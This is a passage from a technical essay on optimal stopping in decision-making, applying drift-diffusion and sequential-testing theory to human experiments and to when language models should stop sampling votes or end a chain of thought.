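where σ₀² is the variance of the initial belief about each option and α is the noise in each signal. With σ₀ = α = 1 and c = 0.05, this gives 0.5 at t = 19 and 0.1 at t = 99. The chooser's estimate of the difference in value is roughly the accumulated difference divided by t, so the threshold on that estimate falls even faster, at the rate 1/t². The threshold on the estimate falls at every moment. The threshold on the accumulated difference always ends at zero, but it can rise along the way.

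The threshold falls partly because new evidence changes a belief less when the belief already rests on a lot of evidence. It also falls because, if the choice is still open after a long time, the two options are probably about equally good. This second reason disappears if every right answer is worth the same. Fudenberg and colleagues cite a 1962 result by Bather for that case, in which the threshold falls more slowly, as 1/√t, so waiting four times as long halves it instead of quartering it. Most tests of reasoning models give the same credit for easy and hard questions, so Bather's case matches them more closely.

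Both results assume a fixed cost of time. They also apply to an observer who maximizes reward rate if the cost equals ρ and the delay between decisions is constant.

### Slow answers and errors

A falling threshold should be visible in how accuracy changes with response time. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if a person faces the same problem repeatedly, slower answers are less accurate exactly when the threshold falls with time, more accurate exactly when it rises, and equally accurate exactly when it is constant. The theorem covers a drift-diffusion process with the same threshold height for both answers.

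The proof compares the chances of reaching the correct and the wrong threshold at time t. If b(t) is the height of the threshold and δ is the size of the drift, the odds of being right are exp(δb(t)/α²). Time affects these odds only through b(t), because not having stopped earlier multiplies both chances by the same factor, which cancels out. In the +1/−1 task, answers to a 70% question are right 97% of the time at a lead of 4, 84% at a lead of 2 and 70% at a lead of 1, regardless of when they come. An observer who starts with a threshold of 4 and lowers it will make most errors late.

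When different problems are pooled, accuracy can fall with response time even if the threshold is constant, because slow answers come disproportionately from hard problems. For problems whose drifts follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, Fudenberg and colleagues show that accuracy falls unless the threshold on the total rises roughly as fast as the square root of time. The total must rise at this same rate to keep confidence constant.

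A reasoning model may be using a constant threshold even if its longer chains of thought are less often right across a set of questions. Repeated attempts at the same question would be a better test. Even these could mislead if some attempts take a more productive approach than others, since drift that varies between attempts can also produce slow errors under a constant threshold.

### Deadlines and changing costs

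Deadlines can make a threshold fall even when difficulty is known. Malhotra and colleagues describe a model by Frazier and Yu in which a deadline arrives at an uncertain time and missing it carries a fixed penalty. The best threshold falls throughout the decision, and it falls more steeply if the deadline is earlier on average or harder to predict. In an earlier model by Rapoport and Burkheimer, the observer knows the maximum number of observations in advance and incurs a penalty for each one, and the threshold falls as fewer observations remain. A hard cap on a reasoning model's output is a deadline of the second kind if the model has access to the cap's value.

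The penalty for gathering evidence can also change during a decision. *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria* (Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which an observer sees two flashing lights and has to decide which flashes more often. A right answer earns 1,000 points and a wrong one loses 500. The observer also loses points for each further observation, 500 in total over 30 observations, and loses another 500 if they haven't answered by then.

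If the penalty for each observation grows over time, the best threshold falls. If the penalty shrinks, the threshold rises until shortly before the deadline and then collapses. Boehm and colleagues measure the threshold as a probability of being right, so in the second case the required confidence rises. The best threshold therefore doesn't always fall with time, whether it is measured as confidence or as a lead.

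### What a constant threshold loses

Boehm and colleagues also calculated how much an observer would lose by using the best constant threshold instead of the best changing one, across 201 combinations of flash rates. The constant threshold achieved at least 95% of the maximum reward rate in 85% of the settings with rising costs and in 95% of those with falling costs. The losses were largest with rising costs and fairly hard questions. On extremely hard questions the loss vanished, because the best policy was to guess immediately, which a constant threshold also allows.

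These figures don't directly measure the loss from mixed difficulty. Within each setting, every question was equally hard, although the observer could be somewhat unsure of the flash rates. Each trial also lasted the same time however quickly the observer answered, so a fast answer spared the observer some sampling but didn't bring the next question any sooner.

Keeping the threshold constant also loses little in a separate calculation for the mixture of 70% questions and coin flips. With a delay of 150 observations, the best constant lead is 3, which yields 4.52 right answers per 1,000 observations. The best falling threshold yields 4.54, or 0.4% more. The threshold's height matters more than whether it falls, because a constant lead of 5, which would be best if every question were informative, yields only 4.41. With a delay of 50, the advantage of the falling threshold is less than 0.1%.

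The constant lead does well because random fluctuations soon end the hopeless questions. A fair coin reaches a lead of 3 after 9 observations on average, which is short compared with a delay of 150. Reaching a lead of 5 takes 25 observations on average.

A constant confidence threshold is far worse in this mixture. To reach 90% confidence, an observer would need evidence that favours one of the two informative hypotheses, "up" or "down", over a coin flip by a factor of at least 8. A fair coin has at most a 1 in 8 chance of ever producing such evidence for each hypothesis, so at least three-quarters of coin-flip questions would never reach 90%. Without a separate rule for giving up, the observer would get stuck on the first of these. A model that stops at a fixed level of confidence faces the same risk if some of its questions are too hard for it.

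### Do people lower their thresholds?

The evidence on people is mixed. Malhotra and colleagues describe two reviews of earlier experiments. Hawkins and colleagues (2015) compared constant and falling thresholds in data from eight studies and found that the human data favoured constant thresholds overall. Voskuilen and colleagues (2016) found the same in five of six experiments on judging numbers of objects or directions of motion.

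Most of these experiments mixed several difficulties. Malhotra and colleagues calculated the best thresholds for similar mixtures and found that nearly all were almost flat. The few that fell did so too slightly for response times to reveal it, so the results don't necessarily show that people depart from the rule. The calculation is approximate because the experiments didn't record how much evidence people drew from each display. Many of the experiments also told participants only to be fast and accurate, so it's unclear what they were trying to maximize.

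Drugowitsch and colleagues found clearer signs of a changing threshold in two monkeys and six highly practised people who judged moving dots. The displays ranged from no common motion to 51.2% of dots moving together. For all eight, a threshold that could vary with time fitted the data better than a constant one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The theory also implies that the threshold should follow the same course on every trial, since the observer doesn't know the difficulty. Consistent with this, recordings from the monkeys' brains showed an urgency signal that grew with time regardless of difficulty.

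They then worked out what cost of looking would make these thresholds optimal. The cost was roughly constant for a short time and then rose. Mixed difficulty and the value of other trials were therefore not enough to explain the behaviour. But the calculation assumes that the observers were optimal, so any other cause of impatience would also show up as a cost. The people's pay didn't depend on their performance, which makes it harder to know what they were aiming for.

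Malhotra and colleagues avoided several of these problems in *Overcoming Indecision*. In their first experiment, 24 people guided a Pac-Man figure through a series of forks in a path. Arrows appeared every 0.2 seconds and pointed to the rewarded branch 70% of the time at some forks and 50% at others. Each reward was worth about two cents, and each game lasted four or five minutes, so slow decisions left less time to earn. In some games all the forks were of one kind and the players knew which, while other games mixed the two kinds and the players couldn't tell which they faced.

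The experimenters recorded every arrow, so they could estimate the lead each person required at each moment. They excluded two people who did no better than chance in the mixed games. As the theory predicts, the remaining players' thresholds sloped downwards more steeply in the mixed games than in the 70% games. The average difference was 16 degrees on a plot of the lead against the number of arrows.

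Thresholds also fell in the 70% games, by 11 degrees on average, although a constant threshold would have earned the most. In games consisting only of coin flips, where the best policy is to guess at once, people still took about a second per decision. The experimenters had told them the probabilities and given them practice at each kind of game.

Malhotra and colleagues suggest that players, like people who are cautious when difficulty is known, allowed for their own imprecision by choosing settings where a small mistake would lose little reward. Across the full series of experiments, players moved their thresholds in the direction that would raise their reward rate but did not reach the maximum.

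Fudenberg and colleagues found some support for falling thresholds in choices between goods. Their approximation to the best threshold described more participants than either a constant threshold or an exponentially falling one. Boehm and colleagues point out that the experiments most often cited for falling thresholds tend to have strict deadlines, long training or some trials with no right answer. Outside such conditions, a person who keeps a constant threshold often loses so little reward that they have hardly any incentive to learn a better rule.

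## Drawing several complete answers and voting

A model can answer the same question several times, starting from scratch each time, and submit the answer that comes up most often. Researchers call this self-consistency. The answers can differ because the model samples its tokens at random. Each complete answer, with its own chain of thought, is one draw and counts as one vote.

Drawing several complete answers and voting is closer to the +1/−1 task than any other way of spending more tokens on a question. Each sentence in a chain of thought depends on the ones before it, but separate answers share only the prompt and the sampling settings, so they are independent and follow the same distribution given the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on 500 mathematics problems, using five sessions of 256 answers per problem from a small Llama model. The success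 rate on a given problem hardly varied between sessions beyond what chance would produce, and the estimated correlation was 0.0007. Votes still differ from the moving dots because each vote is categorical, naming one of several answers, whereas the dots supply evidence with Gaussian noise.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 70% of the time. Each vote for an answer raises the log odds that it is right by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A lead of four votes gives log odds of 3.4, so the leading answer has a 97% chance of being right. Stopping at that lead takes about 9.3 draws on average, while a majority vote of fixed size needs 19 draws for the same error rate.

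This rule is again the SPRT. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, give the required lead for a hit rate p and an error tolerance δ as ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up. *ConSol* (2025) had already used the SPRT to stop repeated sampling, with a fixed vote of 40 draws as its baseline. The rule saves tokens but not necessarily time, because 19 draws can run in parallel, while in a sequential rule each decision to draw again depends on the answers so far.

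The lead of four comes from the 97% target, and maximizing reward rate would rarely produce the same number. If wrong answers only waste time, four is the best lead when the overhead between questions takes as long as roughly 61 to 138 complete answers. The real overhead is mostly reading the prompt, which usually takes far less time than one answer. Whenever the overhead is below about 11 answers, the best policy is to draw at most one answer per question.

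Voting makes more sense when wrong answers do harm. With an overhead of a tenth of an answer, it is best to stop when one answer leads by four votes if a wrong answer loses between about 5 and 9.5 times as much as a right one earns. For a customer who pays by the draw, a lead of four is best if being right instead of wrong is worth the price of between 73 and 152 draws.

### Many possible answers

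Most questions have more than two possible answers. Huang and colleagues propose a rule that starts from a prior about the shape of the model's answer distribution. For example, the prior might be that the most common answer gets 60% of draws, the next 30% and the last 10%, without specifying which answer is which.

Suppose one answer now has three votes and another has one. There are six ways to match these two answers to the three percentages, and Bayes' rule weights each match by the probability it gives these votes. The two matches in which the leader is the 60% answer have a combined weight of 0.6³ × 0.3 + 0.6³ × 0.1 = 0.0864, out of a total of 0.1062. So there is an 81% probability that the leader is the model's most common answer, or mode. The rule is to keep drawing answers until this probability reaches 1 − δ.

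With many possible answers, the number of matches grows very quickly, so Huang and colleagues track only the leading counts. Their preferred version keeps the votes for the leader, the votes for the runner-up and the total for all other answers. The resulting probability is the average of the exact probabilities over all the full counts consistent with these three numbers, so pooling the other answers loses information but introduces no bias.

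They prove that, for a known shape, this version needs as few draws as the exact calculation as δ approaches zero. A vote for the most common answer raises its log odds over the second most common by ln(p₁/p₂), a vote for the second lowers them by the same amount, and any other vote leaves them unchanged. The average evidence per draw is therefore (p₁ − p₂) ln(p₁/p₂), and the expected number of draws is approximately ln(1/δ) divided by that. For a 95% target, this formula gives about 11 draws if the top two answers have shares of 50% and 20%, and about 2,600 if they have shares of 36% and 34%.

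In practice the shape for a new question is unknown, so the rule averages over shapes recorded on earlier questions, giving more weight to those that fit the votes so far. Tracking the top two counts still beats rules that use no prior, again in the limit of small δ, though it may no longer match the exact calculation. Tracking only the leader can perform very badly. For example, if the recorded shapes include one with a 51% favourite far ahead of the rest and another with two answers at 49% and 48%, a leader with about half the votes could be either the clear favourite or one of the two near-equals.

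This is a fixed-confidence rule, not a reward-rate rule. The user chooses δ, and the calculation includes neither the tokens each draw uses nor the reward those tokens would earn elsewhere. The rule draws the most answers for questions whose top two answers are nearly tied, however little the answer is worth. *BEACON* (2025) does include a penalty for each draw, but it chooses among answers by a reward model's score instead of by votes.

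### What the savings amount to

Huang and colleagues compare their rule with a 2023 rule from Aggarwal and colleagues that uses no prior information about shapes. According to *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), the older rule considers only the votes for the top two answers, treats every possible split between them as equally likely beforehand, and stops once the leader probably has more than half. Four identical answers in a row give 97% confidence that it does.

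In a simulation with eight possible answers and a 95% target, the rule with a known prior took 12.4 draws on average and the older rule took 24.6. But the older rule found the mode 99.5% of the time, against 96.4% for the rule with a known prior, so part of the saving comes from overshooting the target by less.

Huang and colleagues also resampled stored answers from three language models, giving the rule only the shapes from other questions. None of the three was a reasoning model, though all wrote out their steps. With a 99% target on grade-school arithmetic, the average number of draws fell from 6.9–8.3 to 2.6–3.8, depending on the model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it fell by 23–32%. Accuracy changed by less than a point in each case. On a harder set about ambiguous pronouns, however, GPT-4o mini needed more draws under the new rule (14.2) than under the old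 one (12.6).

With a 95% target, the new rule stopped after one draw on CommonsenseQA for two of the three models. For one of them, Qwen-2.5-72B, accuracy was 86.3% with one draw and 87.2% with the older rule's 5.3 draws. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the extra draws would raise the reward rate only if the overhead between questions exceeded the equivalent of about 400 complete answers, so an operator with a long queue would do better to take the first answer.

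### More evidence from each draw

At the end of a chain of thought on a multiple-choice question, the model might give the four options probabilities of 26%, 43%, 21% and 10%, but voting counts only the option it picks. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses all four probabilities, and needed 46–96% fewer draws than counting votes on a general-knowledge test with three small models. Its rule also stops at a fixed confidence that the leading answer is the mode.

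The saving depends on the model being unsure when it answers. If the model is nearly certain at the end of every chain, the probabilities add almost no information to the vote. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even when a draw disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically preferred that draw's answer to the next option by odds of hundreds of millions to one, so reading the probabilities would save little there.

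A second model can also provide evidence. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a proposed solution is correct. Suppose one model accepts 95% of correct solutions but rejects only 60% of wrong ones. When it accepts a solution, the odds that the solution is correct rise by a factor of 2.4 (0.95/0.40). When it rejects one, the odds that the solution is wrong rise by a factor of 12 (0.60/0.05). Another model's acceptances may be stronger evidence than its rejections.

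The method adds up the log likelihood ratios and queries one model when the total leans towards "correct" and another when it leans towards "wrong". In each case it uses the model that provides the most evidence for its combined cost in money and waiting time. Li and colleagues prove that, as the permitted error shrinks, the ratio of this method's cost to that of the best policy using any number of models approaches one. They also find that when each response is weak evidence and the error target is very strict, the cheapest plan with a fixed number of queries costs four times as much as sequential querying. In the four-vote example, where the evidence is stronger and the target looser, sequential querying saves only a factor of two.

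Here too the user sets the error target, so the method optimizes which model to ask but not how much certainty to require. It also assumes that, given the true answer, each response is independent of the earlier ones. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy, price and speed of 18 models on judging solutions to university mathematics problems, but simulated independent responses at those average rates. A model with 80% accuracy might judge the same 80% of solutions correctly every time and the other 20% incorrectly every time. Asking it again would then add no information, but the simulation could not show this.

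### When the hit rate varies between questions

Draws are independent only for a given question, because the hit rate varies from one question to the next. Voting is therefore a case of mixed difficulty, so the best threshold can fall over time, since a long wait suggests that the question is hard.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on half of all two-answer questions and 50% of the time on the other half. The first draw raises its expected chance of choosing the right answer by 15 percentage points. The expected gain from another draw falls to 6.2 points when the answers are tied at three votes each, 2.9 at five each and 1.9 at six each. If a right answer is worth 50 draws, another draw is worthwhile only if it adds at least 2 points, so the model should pick either answer at six votes each and move on.

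The older voting rule instead requires a larger lead as votes accumulate, to keep its confidence constant. With its even prior over splits, a lead of four gives 97% confidence at 4–0, 87% at 8–4 and 74% at 20–16. Huang and colleagues' rule allows for mixed difficulty when it calculates the probability, but still compares the result with a fixed 1 − δ. In practice, a cap on the number of draws stops both rules from running too long on contested questions.

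No published experiment appears to have tested a falling threshold in voting. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) come close in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, where they suggest that a problem may be intractable for a model whose answers still vary after much effort, and that this would also justify stopping.

Bahuguna tested nearly the opposite policy on two small models that were not trained to reason. The policy drew eight answers, accepted the most common one if it had at least three-quarters of the votes, and otherwise took a vote of 64. For the two models, this used 63% and 71% as many draws as always voting with 64, and accuracy was within 0.2 points of that baseline. Compared with always voting with 32, it used 26% and 43% more draws and improved accuracy by less than a point. Drawing many more answers on contested questions therefore helped little, as the theory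 would suggest, but the experiment didn't include a policy that stops early on those questions.

### When the model's favourite answer is wrong

The main objection to all these rules is that votes converge on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. When that answer is wrong, drawing more answers makes it more likely to win. Bay and Yearick found at least one right answer among 256 draws on 88% of their problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. Voting was already almost that accurate with 64 draws.

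On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna found that a vote among 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on most questions: 57% for the Qwen model and 66% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions. Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. So even when a stopping rule has identified the most common answer with 95% confidence, that answer can be far less than 95% likely to be correct.

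Drawing the answers independently doesn't prevent this, because they all come from the same distribution. If one particular mistake is likely under that distribution, many draws will repeat it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match, using two Qwen3 models that can reason or answer directly with the same weights. Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. On AIME problems, for example, the smaller model's rate rose from 14% to 26%.

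Reasoning also reduced the number of questions where this mattered. The share of questions on which fewer than half the draws were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, voting over eight draws removed about a quarter of the errors of a single draw, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. But the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, so the seven extra draws raised their accuracy by only 1.1 points.

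One reply to the objection is that the right answer can win the vote without a majority. In Bay and Yearick's data, a single draw was right about 27% of the time, and the vote was right 45% of the time. More than half of the vote's successes came from problems where most draws were wrong, but the wrong answers were too scattered for any of them to win.

Huang and colleagues point out that stopping early sometimes means submitting the runner-up, which may be right when the favourite is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, the favourite was right 87.6% of the time, and one of the top two answers was right 93.3% of the time. The runner-up was right on only about 6% of questions, so this is a weak general reason to stop early.

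Attempts to correct the vote have had limited success. Althoubi tried weighting votes by measures of the model's confidence in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of comparisons. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* proposes having the model reason in words on some draws and write a program on others, so that agreement between the two is stronger evidence. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines replacing the winning answer after further checks, including checks by another model. A second model could improve on a weaker model's votes, but the comparisons did not show an advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

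The reward-rate rule can at least account for questions where the model's favourite answer is wrong. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of two-answer questions and 30% of the time on the rest, and you can't tell from the votes which kind a question is. A lead of four still identifies the favourite with 97% confidence, but the leading answer is right only 78% of the time, and no number of votes can raise this above 80%. A rule that requires a 95% chance of being right would therefore never stop. A rule that weighs accuracy against further draws would still stop. Each vote adds only 60% of the accuracy it would add if the favourite were always right, so someone who values a right answer at 100 draws should stop at a lead of three instead of four.

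## One chain of thought and confidence that rises in jumps

Reasoning models normally write one long chain of thought instead of several separate answers. Because each sentence continues the text before it, a mistake near the start can affect everything that follows.

### Four assumptions that a chain of thought breaks

The standard derivation assumes that observations are independent, that evidence accumulates at a constant average rate, that the decision-maker knows how likely each observation is under each answer, and that every observation brings new data from the world.

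Log odds add only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If a model checks a calculation twice by the same method, the second check will probably repeat any mistake in the first, so it deserves much less weight. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured how mistakes carry forward. They had a second model continue unfinished chains that led the first model to a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, the second model ended with the right answer in 43–68% of cases, depending on the pair of models, when it received the first fifth of the chain, but in only 26–50% when it received the first four-fifths. Part of the drop is due to selection, since questions that a model still gets wrong late in a chain tend to be harder. But the second model also ended with the same wrong answer as the first more often, in 30–57% of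 cases after four-fifths of the chain compared with 15–33% after one-fifth.

The likelihoods are also hard to determine. An observer can learn through practice how informative the moving dots are, but nobody knows how much more often a sentence such as "so n must be even" occurs in chains heading for the right answer than in other chains. A designer can instead record many chains and count how often answers at each level of confidence are right. This replaces the likelihoods with a forecast of whether an answer is right, which needs correction because models become more overconfident as they think longer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in the confidence that models state in words.

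A model that can't search or run code also gets no new data while it thinks. The question already determines the answer, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would know it at once. The model's chain of thought supplies the results of computation, which still count as evidence because they change the probability that an answer is right.

Ballon and colleagues checked that accuracy depends on these results and not just on the length of the text. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test, the full chain raised the accuracy of five models by 18–33 points. The same number of random tokens changed it by −4 to +4 points, and a chain about a different question changed it by −18 to +3. The right chain with its tokens shuffled raised accuracy by at most 11 points.

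An observer who watches the dots for long enough will become nearly certain of their common direction, even if the motion is faint, because the display keeps supplying new data. A model gets no new data while it thinks, so thinking longer may not help. If it lacks a necessary idea, it can keep computing without getting closer to the answer.

The assumption of a steady trend fails too, because much of the rise in confidence can come from a single sentence.

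### What survives without Gaussian evidence

The comparison between the value of continuing and its cost needs none of these assumptions. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou and colleagues write the value of continuing as

(chance that the final answer will be right) − (chance that the current answer is right) − (price per token × expected further tokens).

They give the example of two chains that each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. In one, the current answer is 75% likely to be right, so the model should stop even if there is no penalty for using more tokens. In the other, the current answer is 25% likely to be right, so continuing to the end raises the chance of a right answer by 25 points. If the penalty is 5 points per thousand tokens, continuing is worthwhile when the chain needs fewer than 5,000 more tokens on average. A forecast of the final result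 is therefore not enough to decide when to stop.

The Bellman equation for mixed difficulty also still holds in principle, because it averages over the possible next positions whatever their distribution. A probability and a time were enough to describe the observer's position for the dots, but the position in a chain of thought is the entire text so far. Nobody can solve the equation for every possible text, so a practical rule has to rely on a forecast from a few measurable features.

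The particular thresholds don't carry over to chains of thought. The constant threshold was best because two observers with equal confidence had the same prospects. Two chains at 60% confidence may have very different prospects if one is a line away from finishing the decisive calculation and the other has no useful approach left to try. The falling thresholds derived from Gaussian evidence have no special justification here either.

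### How to test confidence for predictable drift

If a stopping rule depends on forecasts, it helps to be able to test them without a theory of how evidence arrives. A calibrated forecast of a fixed event should not drift predictably. Suppose a model's forecast of ending with the right answer is 60%, and you know that such forecasts usually rise to 70% over the next thousand tokens. Then the forecast should already be 70%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) adds that only the direction of the next change has to be unpredictable, so you may still know that a large change is coming.

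Answer confidence is different because it follows whichever answer is in the lead. In the +1/−1 task with 70% questions, it always rises from 50% to 70% after the first observation, while the probability of "up" moves to either 70% or 30% and stays at 50% on average. A predictable rise in answer confidence is therefore not a fault as long as accuracy rises with it. Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose at similar rates for right and wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed for most models as the chain went on.

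The test regresses the change in the forecast from one fixed checkpoint to the next on what was known at the first, such as the forecast itself and the tokens used so far. All the coefficients should be zero, apart from sampling error. Chains that finish between checkpoints have to stay in the data, with a final value of 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong.

Sorting the chains by outcome invalidates the test. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes successful reasoning as having positive drift, but even a perfectly calibrated forecast rises on average among chains that turn out to be right.

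He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used the simplest version in *Martingale Score*, regressing each change in belief on the belief before it. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject that used a chain of thought. It averaged 0.04 per reasoning step for forecasts of events and 0.10 for value questions from an online debate forum. With a slope of 0.10, the change in a belief of 80% is on average 6 points higher than the change in a belief of 20%, so the models tended to become more convinced of what they already thought.

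A second model scored the beliefs by reading the text. Random errors in its scores would have lowered the slope, because an overestimate of the earlier belief makes the next change look like a fall. But if the reasoning merely sounded more emphatic towards the end, the slope would be too high. None of the questions were mathematical, so the result may not carry over to the chains discussed below.

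Another test compares the sum of a forecast's squared changes with the uncertainty it removes. If a forecast goes straight from 50% to 100%, the squared change is 0.25, which equals the fall in p(1 − p), the variance of the outcome. If it goes from 50% to 90%, back to 50% and then to 100%, the squared changes add up to 0.57, but the variance still falls by 0.25. A calibrated forecast can do this occasionally, but if the squared changes exceed the fall in variance on average, the forecast is overreacting.

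Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of continuing more directly, by branching. They selected 379 places where a small model's chain of thought held the right answer, regardless of how the chain ended, and generated four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the places, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

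The answer was already right at every one of these points, so it could become wrong but could not improve. A real stopping rule has to work without the answer key, and among all unfinished chains the current answer improved on average. Even a rule that used the answer key to stop each chain at its best checkpoint raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the small model and 2.5 for a larger one, though it saved 39% of the tokens. For these models, the main reason to stop early is to save tokens.

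### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a chain of thought where the answer forms. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), AIME 2025, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA Diamond. They cut each chain after every sentence, ended the thinking there and had the model complete a boxed answer. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer's first token.

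For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, confidence was usually close either to its level without thinking or to its level after the full chain. Across 3,119 of this model's chains, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary.

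The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the dataset. It typically came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma 4's chains and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's. Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so hedging is a poor sign that the answer is still undecided.

To see which part of the chain the answer depends on, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

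The comparison is biased towards their conclusion that the later text hardly matters. Chains with corrupted endings kept their earlier text intact, so the model could still read the original working, whereas chains with corrupted beginnings stopped at the boundary and left it no clean copy. Corrupting half the numbers in the ending also changes 28% of answers, so the model is still using that text to some extent.

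Forcing an answer after every sentence takes too much compute for normal use. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect when the final answer has formed. On MATH-500, stopping after two positive readings in a row would save a median of 35% of thinking tokens for gpt-oss-20b, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for Gemma 4. But for Gemma 4, the probe fired before the boundary in 16% of chains and missed it in 25%. On the datasets it was not trained on, the probe saved gpt-oss-20b 25% of tokens on AIME, 6% on ZebraLogic and 35% on GPQA Diamond. Accuracy fell most on ZebraLogic, from 97% to 86%.

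### How sharp are the jumps?

The selection of chains makes jumps look more common than they are. Scalena and colleagues kept only chains where the model was wrong without thinking and where thinking raised its confidence by at least 0.5, so every chain in the sample contains a large rise. The sample excludes questions that need no thinking and questions where thinking doesn't help.

You also can't identify the largest jump, and therefore the boundary, until the chain has ended, because a larger jump could still come later. A rule that stops during the chain can detect a jump, but it can only predict whether the answer will last.

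Probabilities also exaggerate jumps compared with log odds. Suppose most sentences add 1 to the log odds of the final answer, but one adds 2.6 and raises the answer's probability from 21% to 79%. The next sentence raises it to 91%. The big step is then 4.6 times as large as the next one in probability, the same ratio as in the gpt-oss-20b chains, but that sentence provided only 2.6 times as much evidence. A steady rise in small equal steps could not produce such a ratio, so the evidence does arrive unevenly, though perhaps less unevenly than the probabilities suggest.

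Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, found jumps without forcing the models to answer. They restarted two 8-billion-parameter models from successive positions in a chain, hundreds of times per position, let them finish, and recorded the final answers. The share of each answer was flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, then changed suddenly at a few points, sometimes after a single token, so forecasts of the final answer can also jump.

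With only 20 continuations per position, though, the measured share of an answer has a standard error of 11 points when its true share is 50%, and this noise can easily look like a jump. The chains were also short, and changes of 20 points or more appeared in only 21 of the 100 questions.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced Qwen3-4B to give an answer after each sentence. The model changed its answer on only 32% of questions, averaged over four kinds of task, and wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change.

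These averages combine very different tasks. When Qwen3-4B had to choose a software tool, its answer changed in about 2% of cases. On mathematics problems with mostly numerical answers, it changed in 81%, with about seven changes per chain. Many of these changes were brief. When Datta and colleagues counted only answers that persisted for several sentences, the average fell to 1.6. The pattern in mathematics is therefore closer to a few lasting changes than to a single jump, and "deciding early" mostly describes the easier tasks. On three harder tests, between 32% and 67% of tokens still came after the last change.

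A check that could have exposed a mistake may have been worth the tokens it used even if the answer stayed the same, because you only know afterwards that the check made no difference.

Ballon and colleagues cut chains at every tenth of their length and found that average accuracy rose gradually, with the steepest gains in the last 40%. Individual chains could still jump suddenly, because the average over many chains is smooth if each one jumps at a different point.

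They also found that 7–11% of GPQA Diamond questions were answered correctly without thinking but incorrectly after the full chain, compared with 4–5% on MMLU-Pro. Some of those initial correct answers must have been lucky guesses, since GPQA questions have only four options. Scalena and colleagues' selection excludes all chains that end in a wrong answer after a correct initial one.

*Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that models forced to stop thinking early often continued their reasoning in the visible answer, which became longer and more accurate. Measurements that allow only a short boxed answer prevent this, so they may overestimate how long a model must think before it can answer. Wei and colleagues also marked by hand where two large models first completed their reasoning on AIME problems. They found no clear pattern in the position of this point, so a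 fixed token limit would be a poor substitute for detecting it.

### A stopping rule for jumps

The following example, which uses invented numbers and comes from none of these studies, describes a chain of thought whose confidence rises in a single jump. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that a question is solvable for the model. If it is, the key step arrives at random at a rate of 0.5 per thousand tokens, so after 2,000 tokens on average. Before the key step, the model's best guess has an expected reward of 0. Afterwards, its answer is right 90% of the time, so the expected reward rises to 0.9. Each thousand tokens reduces the reward by 0.05.

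After confidence jumps, further tokens add nothing, so the model should stop immediately. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes two AIME 2025 chains in which the model found the right answer but went on to try other approaches and ran out of tokens without answering.

Before the jump, every token without a solution makes it more likely that the question is unsolvable. After t thousand tokens, a solvable question is still unsolved with probability e^(−0.5t), so the odds that the question is solvable have fallen from 4 to 4e^(−0.5t). If p is the current probability that the question is solvable, continuing gains 0.5 × 0.9 × p = 0.45p per thousand tokens. This equals the penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens when p is one-ninth, or odds of 1 to 8. Solving 4e^(−0.5t) = 1/8 gives t = 2 ln 32 = 6.93, so the model should give up after about 6,900 tokens without a jump.

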